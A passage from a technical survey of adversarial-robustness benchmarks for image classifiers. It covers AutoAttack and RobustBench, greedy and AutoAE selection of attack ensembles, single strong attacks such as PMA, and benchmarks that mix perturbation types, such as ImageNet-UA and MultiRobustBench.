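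On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 fooled the network every time, but only 0.33% of its images also escaped the detector. The figure was 47.00% for DeepFool and 40.67% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which look for small changes. Reducing AutoAttack's budget helped only up to a point:

| Budget | Fooled the network | Fooled the network and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
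| 8/255 | 100% | 0.33% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 2.67% |
| 2/255 | 94.41% | 15.11% |
| 1/255 | 56.39% | 18.79% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14% | 11.80% |

They also argue that results on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images may not apply to larger ones. On ImageNet, against a detector that sees only the image, 11.00% of AutoAttack's images fooled the classifier undetected at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.67% did at 128 × 128. DeepFool's rate stayed near 50% at both sizes.

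These results show that an attack using the full budget can be easy to detect. This isn't specific to AutoAttack, since PGD at the same budget never escaped the detector on CIFAR-10 and BIM escaped it only 0.67% of the time. Being able to detect these attacks doesn't mean that the network is safer than its robust accuracy suggests, for three reasons.

The network had no defence, so DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner could fool it with tiny changes. An adversarially trained network would force them to make larger changes, which might be easier to detect. AutoAttack's FAB also looks for small changes, but AutoAttack runs each attack only on images that the earlier attacks failed to break. On an undefended network, APGD would have left almost no images for FAB.

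Second, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both a classifier and its detector with an attack designed for the pair, so a fair test of this detector would also need an adaptive attack.

Third, RobustBench tests whether an error exists within the perturbation budget, and a detector that catches one adversarial image may still miss another. A system with a detector has a different threat model and needs its own test.

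The objection about image size applies more to the CIFAR-10 leaderboard than to RobustBench as a whole, which also ranks ImageNet models and uses a smaller perturbation budget for them. But the ImageNet scores measure only robustness to norm-bounded changes. Croce and colleagues agree that this robustness is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

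In an example from their own documentation, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while a network with 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack correctly classified only 31.1%. However, they note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

### Defences that RobustBench excludes

RobustBench's admission rules exclude whole families of defences. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer testing fewer defences reliably to risking drastic overestimates of robustness. We therefore can't tell from RobustBench whether an excluded defence is the best overall.

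The main alternative is to accept every defence and rely on people to attack it. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims of robustness this way and ran no standard attack. Croce and colleagues say that outside evaluations were too rare for RobustML to give a full picture of the field. RobustBench's standard test at least gives every admitted model a first score, which an adaptive attack can then lower. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation. Other researchers have since proposed ensembles of attacks that they claim are stronger.

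## Choosing a small set of attacks by algorithm

Croce and Hein used their own judgement to pick AutoAttack's four attacks, looking for ones that fail in different ways. If we already know which images each candidate attack breaks, an algorithm can instead search for the few attacks that together break the most images, regardless of which categories the attacks belong to.

### Selection as a coverage problem

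For a set of attacks S, let Q(S) be the share of images that at least one attack in S breaks. If the model classifies all the images correctly before the attack, its per-example worst-case accuracy is 1 − Q(S). The set that breaks the most images therefore gives the lowest, and so the most accurate, score.

Suppose a benchmark has room for two of these four attacks, which we have run on twelve images:

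| Attack | Category | Images broken |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradient | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Targeted attack | gradient | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| FAB | gradient | 4, 5, 6, 9 |
| Square Attack | score | 1, 2, 10 |

Greedy selection starts with the attack that breaks the most images, which is PGD. It then adds the attack that breaks the most of the six survivors. The targeted attack breaks two of them, and FAB and Square Attack break one each, so the targeted attack comes second. This is how greedy selection compares with two other ways of choosing:

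| Rule | Attacks chosen | Images broken | Images surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of each category | PGD, Square Attack | 7 | 5 |
| Greedy | PGD, targeted attack | 8 | 4 |
| Best possible pair | targeted attack, FAB | 9 | 3 |

The best pair of attacks leaves out PGD, even though PGD is the strongest single attack. Greedy selection can't find this pair because it chooses PGD first and never drops an attack it has chosen.

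### What greedy selection guarantees

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, prove that the number of images broken by a set of attacks is submodular, meaning that an attack never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Their proof considers each image separately. An attack adds an image to the total only if no attack already in the set breaks it, and any image broken by the smaller set is also broken by the larger one.

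This property limits how badly greedy selection can do. Suppose the best set of k attacks breaks a share Q* of the images, and greedy selection has reached Q so far. Adding all k of the best attacks would gain at least Q* − Q. Because gains diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that much, so at least one of the k attacks would gain (Q* − Q)/k or more on its own. The greedy choice gains at least as much, which leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap. After k choices:

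Q* − Q ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · Q* < Q*/e

Greedy selection therefore breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best set. The exact bound is 75% for two attacks and 68% for four. In the twelve-image example, greedy selection broke eight images out of a possible nine, or 89%.

This guarantee is too loose to support a leaderboard. If the best four attacks break 60% of the images, robust accuracy is 40%, but greedy selection is only guaranteed to break 41%, which would give a robust accuracy of 59%. The guarantee also compares greedy selection only with other sets from the same pool. If none of the four attacks above can break image 11, no selection from them would reveal that it is vulnerable.

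Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and Liu and colleagues note that guaranteeing any fixed share of the best set's score above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard too. For a small pool, though, we can check every set. Ten attacks give only 210 sets of four, and once we have stored which images each attack breaks, we can score a set by counting the images it breaks. The 576 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues built would give about 4.5 billion sets of four, so greedy selection is much more useful there.

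### AutoAE

AutoAE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, chooses both the attacks and the number of steps each one runs. In every round, it adds the attack A and number of steps t with the highest value of

[Q(S with A run for t steps) − Q(S)] / t

Dividing by t can change which attack comes next. Suppose PGD and FAB each take 100 steps in the twelve-image example and the targeted attack takes 300. After PGD, FAB adds one image in 100 steps, while the targeted attack adds two in 300, or 0.67 per 100 steps, so AutoAE would choose FAB next.

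AutoAE stops when the best remaining choice breaks no new images or would exceed the limit on total steps. If the same attack appears twice, AutoAE keeps only the longer run. This assumes the longer run breaks every image the shorter one did, which isn't certain for APGD because its step sizes depend on the length of the run.

Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE breaks at least 63% as many images as any ensemble from the pool could break in the same number of steps. They also prove that, with no limit on total steps, the average number of steps AutoAE needs to break an image is at most four times the lowest possible. The second result is of little use for robust models, because this average is infinite for every ensemble if even one image withstands every attack in the pool.

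The ℓ∞ pool had five attacks: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, CW and MultiTargeted. The ℓ2 pool also had DDN. Each attack had eight possible lengths and one start, and an ensemble could use at most 1,000 steps in total. To choose the ensembles, Liu and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images on one adversarially trained network per norm. They used networks ranked 49th and 14th on the respective RobustBench leaderboards to test whether attacks chosen on weaker defences would work on stronger ones.

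AutoAE ran for seven rounds under ℓ∞ and five under ℓ2. After it removed shorter runs of the same attack, four attacks remained for ℓ∞ and three for ℓ2. Both ensembles contain MultiTargeted and the two versions of APGD. All the candidates are white-box gradient attacks, so a benchmark with one attack per access category could have kept only one of them. Five attacks and eight lengths give only about 59,000 possible ℓ∞ ensembles, so Liu and colleagues could have checked them all.

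They then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 of the top defences on RobustBench as of January 2022:

| Leaderboard | Defences | Lower accuracy than AutoAttack | Equal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 to 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

AutoAE never did worse than AutoAttack, and on 29 of the defences it gave the lowest accuracy known at the time. Most of the gains are tiny, and 17 of the 20 on the first leaderboard are below 0.1 points. The 3.28-point drop under ℓ2 comes from a single network and needs an independent check, because the drop on the other 14 was at most 0.10 points.

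Even AutoAE's small gains over AutoAttack changed the order of some defences. On CIFAR-10, one network had higher robust accuracy than another under AutoAttack (59.64% to 59.53%) but lower under AutoAE (59.18% to 59.38%). On ImageNet, the network from Wong and colleagues' work on FGSM training fell from 26.24% under AutoAttack to 24.80% under AutoAE, below a network that it had led by almost one percentage point. The order stayed reversed when Liu and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet test images instead of 5,000.

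AutoAE also took less computation, using 1,000 steps compared with up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for AutoAttack. Its images transferred better too. In six tests of images crafted against one CIFAR-10 defence and tried on another, accuracy was 1.1 to 1.6 points lower with AutoAE's images than with AutoAttack's.

One accuracy figure reported by Liu and colleagues is probably a mistake. They built a new ℓ∞ ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 network and reported 46.3% accuracy, compared with 66.53% under the general ensemble. The new ensemble used only standard attacks (MultiTargeted, FAB, CW and APGD with cross-entropy), and a later test of the same network with 17 gradient attacks gave 66.52%.

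### Attacks for every budget at once

AutoAE chooses attacks for a single ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. One run gives a result for every ε, because an image counts as broken at ε if the change found is no larger than ε. For each image, an ensemble keeps the smallest change found by any of its attacks.

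Scionis and colleagues score an ensemble by its optimality, as in AttackBench, where 100% is the score of the entire pool run at full length. Their greedy method repeatedly gives one attack more queries, choosing the increase that raises average optimality the most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Gains diminish here too, because an attack helps on an image only if it finds a smaller change than the current best. But they call their method a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it.

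Their pool contains seven attack algorithms, including a minimum-norm version of APGD that they developed. Besides its ordinary run, an algorithm can have nine targeted runs and, if it supports them, five random restarts. Each run can use at most 1,000 queries. The researchers chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. They built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before.

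In the largest ensembles, most queries go to repeated runs of a few strong algorithms. Under ℓ0, σ-zero gets 8,500 of the 12,000 queries. Under ℓ∞, APGD gets 7,500, split between the cross-entropy and DLR losses, while FMN gets a single run of 1,000. PDPGD gets 3,500 queries in this ensemble but none in the two smaller ℓ∞ ensembles. The algorithm can therefore choose another start of a strong attack over the first run of a different one, which a rule of one attack per category doesn't allow.

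These are the numbers of held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Over the whole range of ε | At the standard ε | Average accuracy at the standard ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack is still the better choice. It needed at most 6,691 queries per image on these models, and the new ensemble beat it on only one model and tied on four. The comparison over the whole range of ε is less certain because AutoAttack works at one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and joined the results with straight lines, which could account for some of the very small differences in optimality.

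The ℓ2 result is more striking, although it comes mostly from models trained against a different norm. One ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. The two methods differed by at most 0.1 points on the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only against ℓ2 attacks, all of which were among the models used to choose the ensembles. AutoAttack may therefore be less reliable when a benchmark tests models under a norm they weren't trained for.

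Adding more queries had diminishing returns. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality on the held-out models from 97.83% to 98.94% under ℓ1, but only from 99.29% to 99.57% under ℓ∞.

### Does a single ε mislead?

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences at ten values of ε using AutoAttack. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted in rank by at least five places across the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two places.

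They propose replacing the score at one ε with a score for the whole curve. For each image, they take the defence that forces the attacker to make the largest change, and combine these results into the curve of an ideal defence. A real defence's score is the area under its own curve as a percentage of the area under the ideal one. Two of the ImageNet networks show how much this can matter under ℓ∞:

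| Network | Accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Whole-curve score |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti | 46.1% | 65.9% |
| Chen | 45.3% | 74.1% |

The network that is slightly ahead at the standard budget is well behind over the whole range of budgets, which a leaderboard with only one ε would not show.

Some changes in rank are unavoidable. At a tiny ε, the ranking is almost the same as the ranking by clean accuracy, and many networks give up clean accuracy for robustness, so they should move up as ε grows. The whole-curve score also depends on a choice about budgets, because it weights every ε equally up to the point where the ideal defence fails. If an application allows changes of at most 4/255, accuracy at 4/255 is more relevant than the whole-curve score. Scionis and colleagues advise checking where on the curve robustness matters for a given use.

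The nested ensembles let us reject some defences early, whichever score we use. Extra queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after all 12,000, we can reject the new defence without running the rest.

### One strong attack against seventeen

All these ensembles would be unnecessary if one attack were strong enough. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which maximizes

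p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. This loss is positive exactly when the model errs, so PMA can't mistake a correctly classified point for a better result than an error, as an attack using cross-entropy can.

PMA takes 100 steps. The first 25 only lower p_y, and the other 75 maximize the full margin. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of the cross-entropy, and PMA uses only the sign of each entry, so in effect it runs 25 steps of cross-entropy PGD and then switches to a better loss.

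The probability margin, like cross-entropy but unlike the DLR loss, has almost no gradient when the model is extremely confident. Xie and colleagues tested PMA on adversarially trained models, which are unlikely to reveal this weakness.

On 29 top models from RobustBench, accuracy under PMA was never more than 0.4 points above accuracy under AutoAttack, and PMA took about 3% as long. The researchers then added 16 more attacks to PMA on the ten CIFAR-10 models and concluded that using 17 attacks instead of one changes robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

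But the largest difference they give, 0.99 points, is between the 17 attacks and AutoAttack, which is itself an ensemble of four attacks. Compared with PMA alone, the 17 attacks lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 points on nine models and by 1.36 points on the tenth, from 68.43% to 67.07%. The claim is therefore true of nine of the ten models. The exception, Mixing, combines a standard classifier with a robust one, and ranked third of the ten under PMA and fifth under all 17 attacks.

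All 17 are also gradient attacks, and most combine PGD or APGD with different losses. The results show that more attacks of this kind add little on adversarially trained networks, but they can't show how much a gradient-free or transfer attack would add.

Xie and colleagues also paired PMA with each of the other attacks in turn, which amounts to the second round of greedy selection. These are some of their results for Mixing:

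| Second attack | Accuracy under this attack alone | Accuracy under PMA and this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Margin Decomposition | 68.59% | 68.26% |
| PGD with alternating losses | 68.98% | 67.96% |
| PGD with the DLR loss | 69.55% | 68.04% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 74.96% | 68.42% |

Margin Decomposition is the strongest of these four on its own, but two weaker attacks lower accuracy more when combined with PMA. This is probably because PMA takes its two-stage procedure from Margin Decomposition, so the two attacks fool the model on mostly the same images. The strongest remaining attack is therefore not always the best one to add.

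On all ten models, the best attack to combine with PMA was some version of targeted APGD. AutoAE also selected a targeted attack for both of its ensembles, and targeted DLR was the most reliable part of AutoAttack. A targeted attack is thus a good second attack to add, even when the first is already very strong. PMA with targeted APGD lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 models and took about a quarter of the time.

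Results from 2026 support using a few gradient attacks under ℓ∞, but not under every norm. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, the 12,000-query ensembles of Scionis and colleagues were within a point of AutoAttack on all 30 of their models. Under ℓ2, they found the gap of almost five points described above. Xie and colleagues tested PMA only under ℓ∞, and Scionis and colleagues didn't include it in their pool. Since the PMA tests, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has also added new entries, including the MeanSparse networks, whose scores fell under adaptive attacks.

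The choice of test images can matter far more than the choice of attack. Xie and colleagues attacked five ImageNet models on a million captioned photographs from the web. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured the share of images on which a model kept its original answer under attack. This share was above 59% on ImageNet's test images and below 19% on the web photographs. Many of the photographs may not fit any ImageNet class, in which case the original answer was probably uncertain and easy to change.

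### Searching for attacks on one defence

An algorithm can search for new attacks each time a defence appears, instead of relying on a fixed set. An automated search presented at NeurIPS in 2021 combines eight known attacks with different losses and settings. It can also remove a layer that blocks gradients, or use a substitute gradient for it. The search tries 64 combinations on 100 images, retests the best quarter on more images, and keeps narrowing the list. It finds up to three attacks this way, in no more time than running four attacks on the full test set.

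Across eight defences, average accuracy was 12.87% under AutoAttack and 9.96% under the attacks from the search. Nearly all of the difference came from unusual defences. Accuracy fell from 22.30% to 12.14% on a randomized defence and from 19.82% to 11.11% on one that masked gradients. On the most robust of the eight, it fell only from 44.78% to 44.69%.

Much of the search is ordinary tuning. In a separate test, it lowered one defence's accuracy from 35.0% to 17.3% just by changing PGD's settings, and the PGD attacks it found usually used more and larger steps. The search automates part of the work of an adaptive attack, but it can only combine the attacks, losses and substitutions that its designers supply.

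A separate search for every defence also makes scores harder to compare, since one search may go better than another. Scores from three repeats of this search were usually within a few tenths of a point of each other, but they differed by more than a point on one defence that masked gradients.

### From old defences to new ones

AutoAE is the best evidence that a set of attacks chosen on old defences works on new ones. Liu and colleagues chose its attacks using two mid-ranked CIFAR-10 networks, and the same attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on stronger networks and on other datasets. Scionis and colleagues found that average optimality on held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the models used to choose the attacks.

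In both cases, though, most of the new defences were of the same kind as the old ones. Scionis and colleagues split their 30 models at random within each dataset, so the held-out models are no newer or more unusual than the others. They also warn that their pool contains only gradient attacks, so it can't properly test defences that mask gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues had already found that the best attacks on an undefended network can be among the worst on an adversarially trained one.

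Greedy selection can make this problem worse, because it drops any attack that breaks no additional images on the defences used to choose the set. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack breaks few images that good gradient attacks miss, so a selection based on those networks would probably leave it out. Yet Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks against the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

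The obvious remedy is to choose attacks using a varied set of defences, counting each defence-image pair as one item to break. The greedy guarantee still holds, but an attack that matters for only one defence in thirty adds little to the total and may not be chosen.

We could instead try to maximize the lowest share of images that the set breaks on any defence. Greedy selection can then fail completely. Suppose attack A breaks half the images on one defence and none on another, and attack B does the reverse. Adding either attack alone doesn't raise the lowest share above zero, so greedy selection stops, although the two together would break half the images on each defence. A simple workaround is to reserve one place in the set for a gradient-free attack and let the algorithm fill the others.

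## Benchmarks that mix different kinds of perturbation

The attack sets described so far combine different search methods, but every attack in a set makes the same kind of change to the image, usually altering pixel values within one norm budget. An attacker might instead rotate the image, bend it or shift its colours. Theory and experiments suggest that robustness carries over only in part between these perturbation types, and that resisting one type can leave a network almost defenceless against another. This is a reason for a benchmark to test several types.

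### A problem where no classifier resists both types

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple problem in which robustness to ℓ∞ changes rules out robustness to ℓ1 changes. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with high probability and −y otherwise.
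- Each of d weak features equals y · η plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d is tiny and α is a constant.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them is informative because the noise mostly cancels out. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. For label +1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

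| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.04 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.04. This moves the sum of the weak features by 400, which reverses its usual sign, but barely changes the strong feature. The ℓ1 attacker can change all the features by a total of 2, which is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

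A classifier that uses all the features faces the same conflict. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and makes its weak features look like those of label −1, while its strong feature still indicates +1. The ℓ1 attacker instead takes an input with label −1 and flips its strong feature to indicate +1, while its weak features still indicate −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and its average accuracy under the strongest attacks is at most 50%, no better than always answering "+1".

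Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. This defeats a classifier that relies on the strong feature, because the attacker can hide it among the weak ones, while the ℓ∞ attack defeats a classifier that ignores it. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifting an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

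Real images are far more complex than this problem, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof shows that the conflict is possible, but measuring its size requires experiments.

### How much robustness real networks lose

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. They trained one network against each type and two against both. One of the two trained on the attacked images from both types, and the other only on whichever attacked version of each image had the higher loss. These are accuracies on 1,000 test images:

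| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attacks | Per-example worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, all attacked images | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, higher loss only | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than in the other direction. The ℓ∞-trained network would rank first in a benchmark that tested only ℓ∞ changes, but it has by far the lowest accuracy in the last column. In 2026, the Auto-ART comparison of RobustBench models found the same weakness against ℓ1 attacks.

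The last column also shows whether each type of attack broke images that the other missed. On the ℓ∞-trained network, the worst case equals the accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, so the ℓ∞ attack broke no image that the ℓ1 attacks missed. On the ℓ1-trained network, the ℓ1 attacks broke only three images that the ℓ∞ attack missed. In both cases, the type that the network had not trained on accounted for all or nearly all of the worst-case failures.

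If the types did not conflict, a single network could at best match the specialised networks, with a worst-case accuracy of 66.2%. The better of the two jointly trained networks fell 5.1 points short. For ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, the shortfall was 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 (65.7% against 71.0%) and 7.6 points on MNIST (83.8% against 91.4%). Networks trained on only one of these two types did far worse. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 8.7% for the network trained on ℓ∞ changes and 0% for the network trained on rotations and shifts.

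Tramèr and Boneh found that, on a given image, the jointly trained networks tended to resist either every type of perturbation or none. The last network in the table withstood the ℓ1 attacks on 625 images, and the ℓ∞ attack fooled it on only 14 of those. Once a network has trained on both types, leaving one out of the test changes the score much less.

### When the best attack changes with the norm

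Results were worse on MNIST, where the best network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together had a worst-case accuracy of only 52.4%. This was partly because training against gradient attacks had caused gradient masking.

The ℓ∞-trained network shows how this happens. Its first layer ignores pixel values below about 0.3, like the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues examined. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past this threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels and cross it, but the gradient gives no hint of which pixels to choose, because it is zero until a pixel has crossed. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, doesn't need this hint:

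| Attack with ℓ2 budget 2 | ℓ∞-trained network | ℓ2-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Boundary attack | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| All ℓ2 attacks together | 11.3% | 71.8% |

When tested only with PGD, the network that had never trained on ℓ2 perturbations appears more robust to them than the one that had. Under ℓ∞, PGD was the stronger attack on this network, leaving 91.1% accuracy compared with 98.5% for the decision-based attack. The best search method for one perturbation type may therefore not work well for another, so a benchmark needs both a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack for each type.

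### Training against a union of norms

The worst case over several norms covers the union of their budgets, since the attacker can use any one of them on each image. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that running a separate PGD attack for each norm makes poor use of this freedom. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), considers every norm at each step of a single attack:

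1. From the current perturbation, take one step suited to each norm.
2. Project each result back into that norm's budget.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The steps differ because each norm limits changes differently. If the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1) and the step size is α, the ℓ∞ step is α · (1, −1), the ℓ2 step is about α · (0.95, −0.32), and the ℓ1 step is α · (1, 0). The pure ℓ1 step changes only one pixel value, which is very slow on a whole image, so both research groups changed many values in each step.

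Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. They then ran several attacks per norm, including gradient-free ones, with ten random restarts for most of them:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
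| Three attacks, highest loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Three attacks, all images | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

ℓ∞ training carried over well to ℓ2 but not to ℓ1. A test with ℓ∞ attacks alone would rank the ℓ∞-trained network first, ahead of MSD by 2.7 points, while the full set of attacks puts it 31.4 points behind. For the MSD network itself, the ℓ∞ test would have been nearly enough, because the other two norms lowered its accuracy by only one more point.

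Training on several types of perturbation doesn't always make a network less robust to each one. The MSD network was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks than the ℓ2-trained network. The ℓ1-trained network resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well but failed against decision-based attacks, so it did badly even against ℓ1 attacks overall. Tramèr and Boneh also found that their ℓ1-trained network overfitted until they randomly varied how many pixel values each training step changed.

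On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% accuracy under all attacks, compared with 42.1% and 34.9% for the two simpler methods. The simpler methods' results also varied much more with the training settings. Training on the attack with the highest loss gave more than 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD gave more than 50% in about 40% of its settings. Almost all these networks had over 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks, and a single gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop.

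### Scoring attacks that the defender has not seen

Maini and colleagues tested their networks mostly on the types of perturbation used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on new types. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six attacks that defenders should not use in training. One changes pixels within an ℓ1 limit, one bends the image (elastic), and one changes the frequency values that a JPEG file stores. The other three add fog, snowflakes or patterns of striped noise (Gabor noise). Each attack uses gradients to search for the most harmful version of its change, so the snow, for example, is lighter than random snowfall but lowers accuracy more.

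A budget of 8 for one attack has nothing to do with a budget of 8 for another, so Kang and colleagues calibrated the strengths by how hard each attack is to resist:

1. They trained networks against each attack at many strengths and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each test strength.
2. They set the minimum at the largest strength where a trained network was still almost as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images.
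3. They set the maximum where accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people.
4. Between these limits, they chose six strengths at which the best accuracies were closest to those for six ℓ∞ budgets.

A defence's score against one attack is

UAR = 100 · (sum of its accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths)

For example, if a defence's six accuracies add up to 240 and the best accuracies add up to 400, its score is 60. The overall score, mUAR, is the average of these scores over the six attacks.

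Testing each attack at several strengths matters because testing at only one can mislead. A network trained on ℓ2 perturbations appeared well defended against weak elastic attacks, but tests with stronger ones showed that its robustness had not carried over.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing ℓ∞ budgets, given here on the 0–255 scale:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
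|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4, so some robustness does carry over to unseen types. From 8 to 16, the network becomes more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to the others, so a benchmark with only ℓ∞ attacks would show only the improvement.

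The loss of clean accuracy doesn't explain the decline, because networks trained with large ℓ2 budgets lost just as much clean accuracy, yet their mean score against the unseen attacks stayed about the same (50.7 and 50.5 at the two largest budgets). ℓ2 training was the best baseline overall. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to it doubled the computation but raised the mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained on one of the unseen attacks scored above 80 against that attack, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

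Some gains against unseen types of perturbation hardly show up under ℓ∞ attacks. Without adversarial training, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised one network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 but its ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

### The metrics of MultiRobustBench

In 2023, Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench, a larger benchmark of this kind for CIFAR-10. It tests 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations:

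| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Largest strength |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Pixel values | 30, 2.5 and 0.1 |
| ReColor | Colours, with similar changes for neighbouring pixels | 0.1 |
| StAdv | Positions of individual pixels | 0.1 |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels, by a smooth warp | just under 1 |
| ℓ1 JPEG, ℓ∞ JPEG | Frequency values in the JPEG format | 20 and 0.2 |
| LPIPS | Anything within a learned distance | 0.5 |

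LPIPS measures how differently a trained network responds to two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than the norms do.

A raw worst case over these attacks would be unfair, Dai and colleagues argue, because one very hard attack could give every defence a low score. Their competitiveness ratio instead compares a defence with a network trained for the attack in question:

CR(f, A) = 100 · Acc(f, A) / Acc*(A)

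Here Acc*(A) is the best accuracy that any model can reach under attack A. This value is unknown, so the benchmark approximates it with the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on that attack. Suppose a defence has 30% accuracy under a colour attack and 5% under a spatial attack, while the networks trained on those attacks average 60% and 50%. The defence's ratios are then 50 and 10, so its average ratio is 30 and its worst-case ratio is 10.

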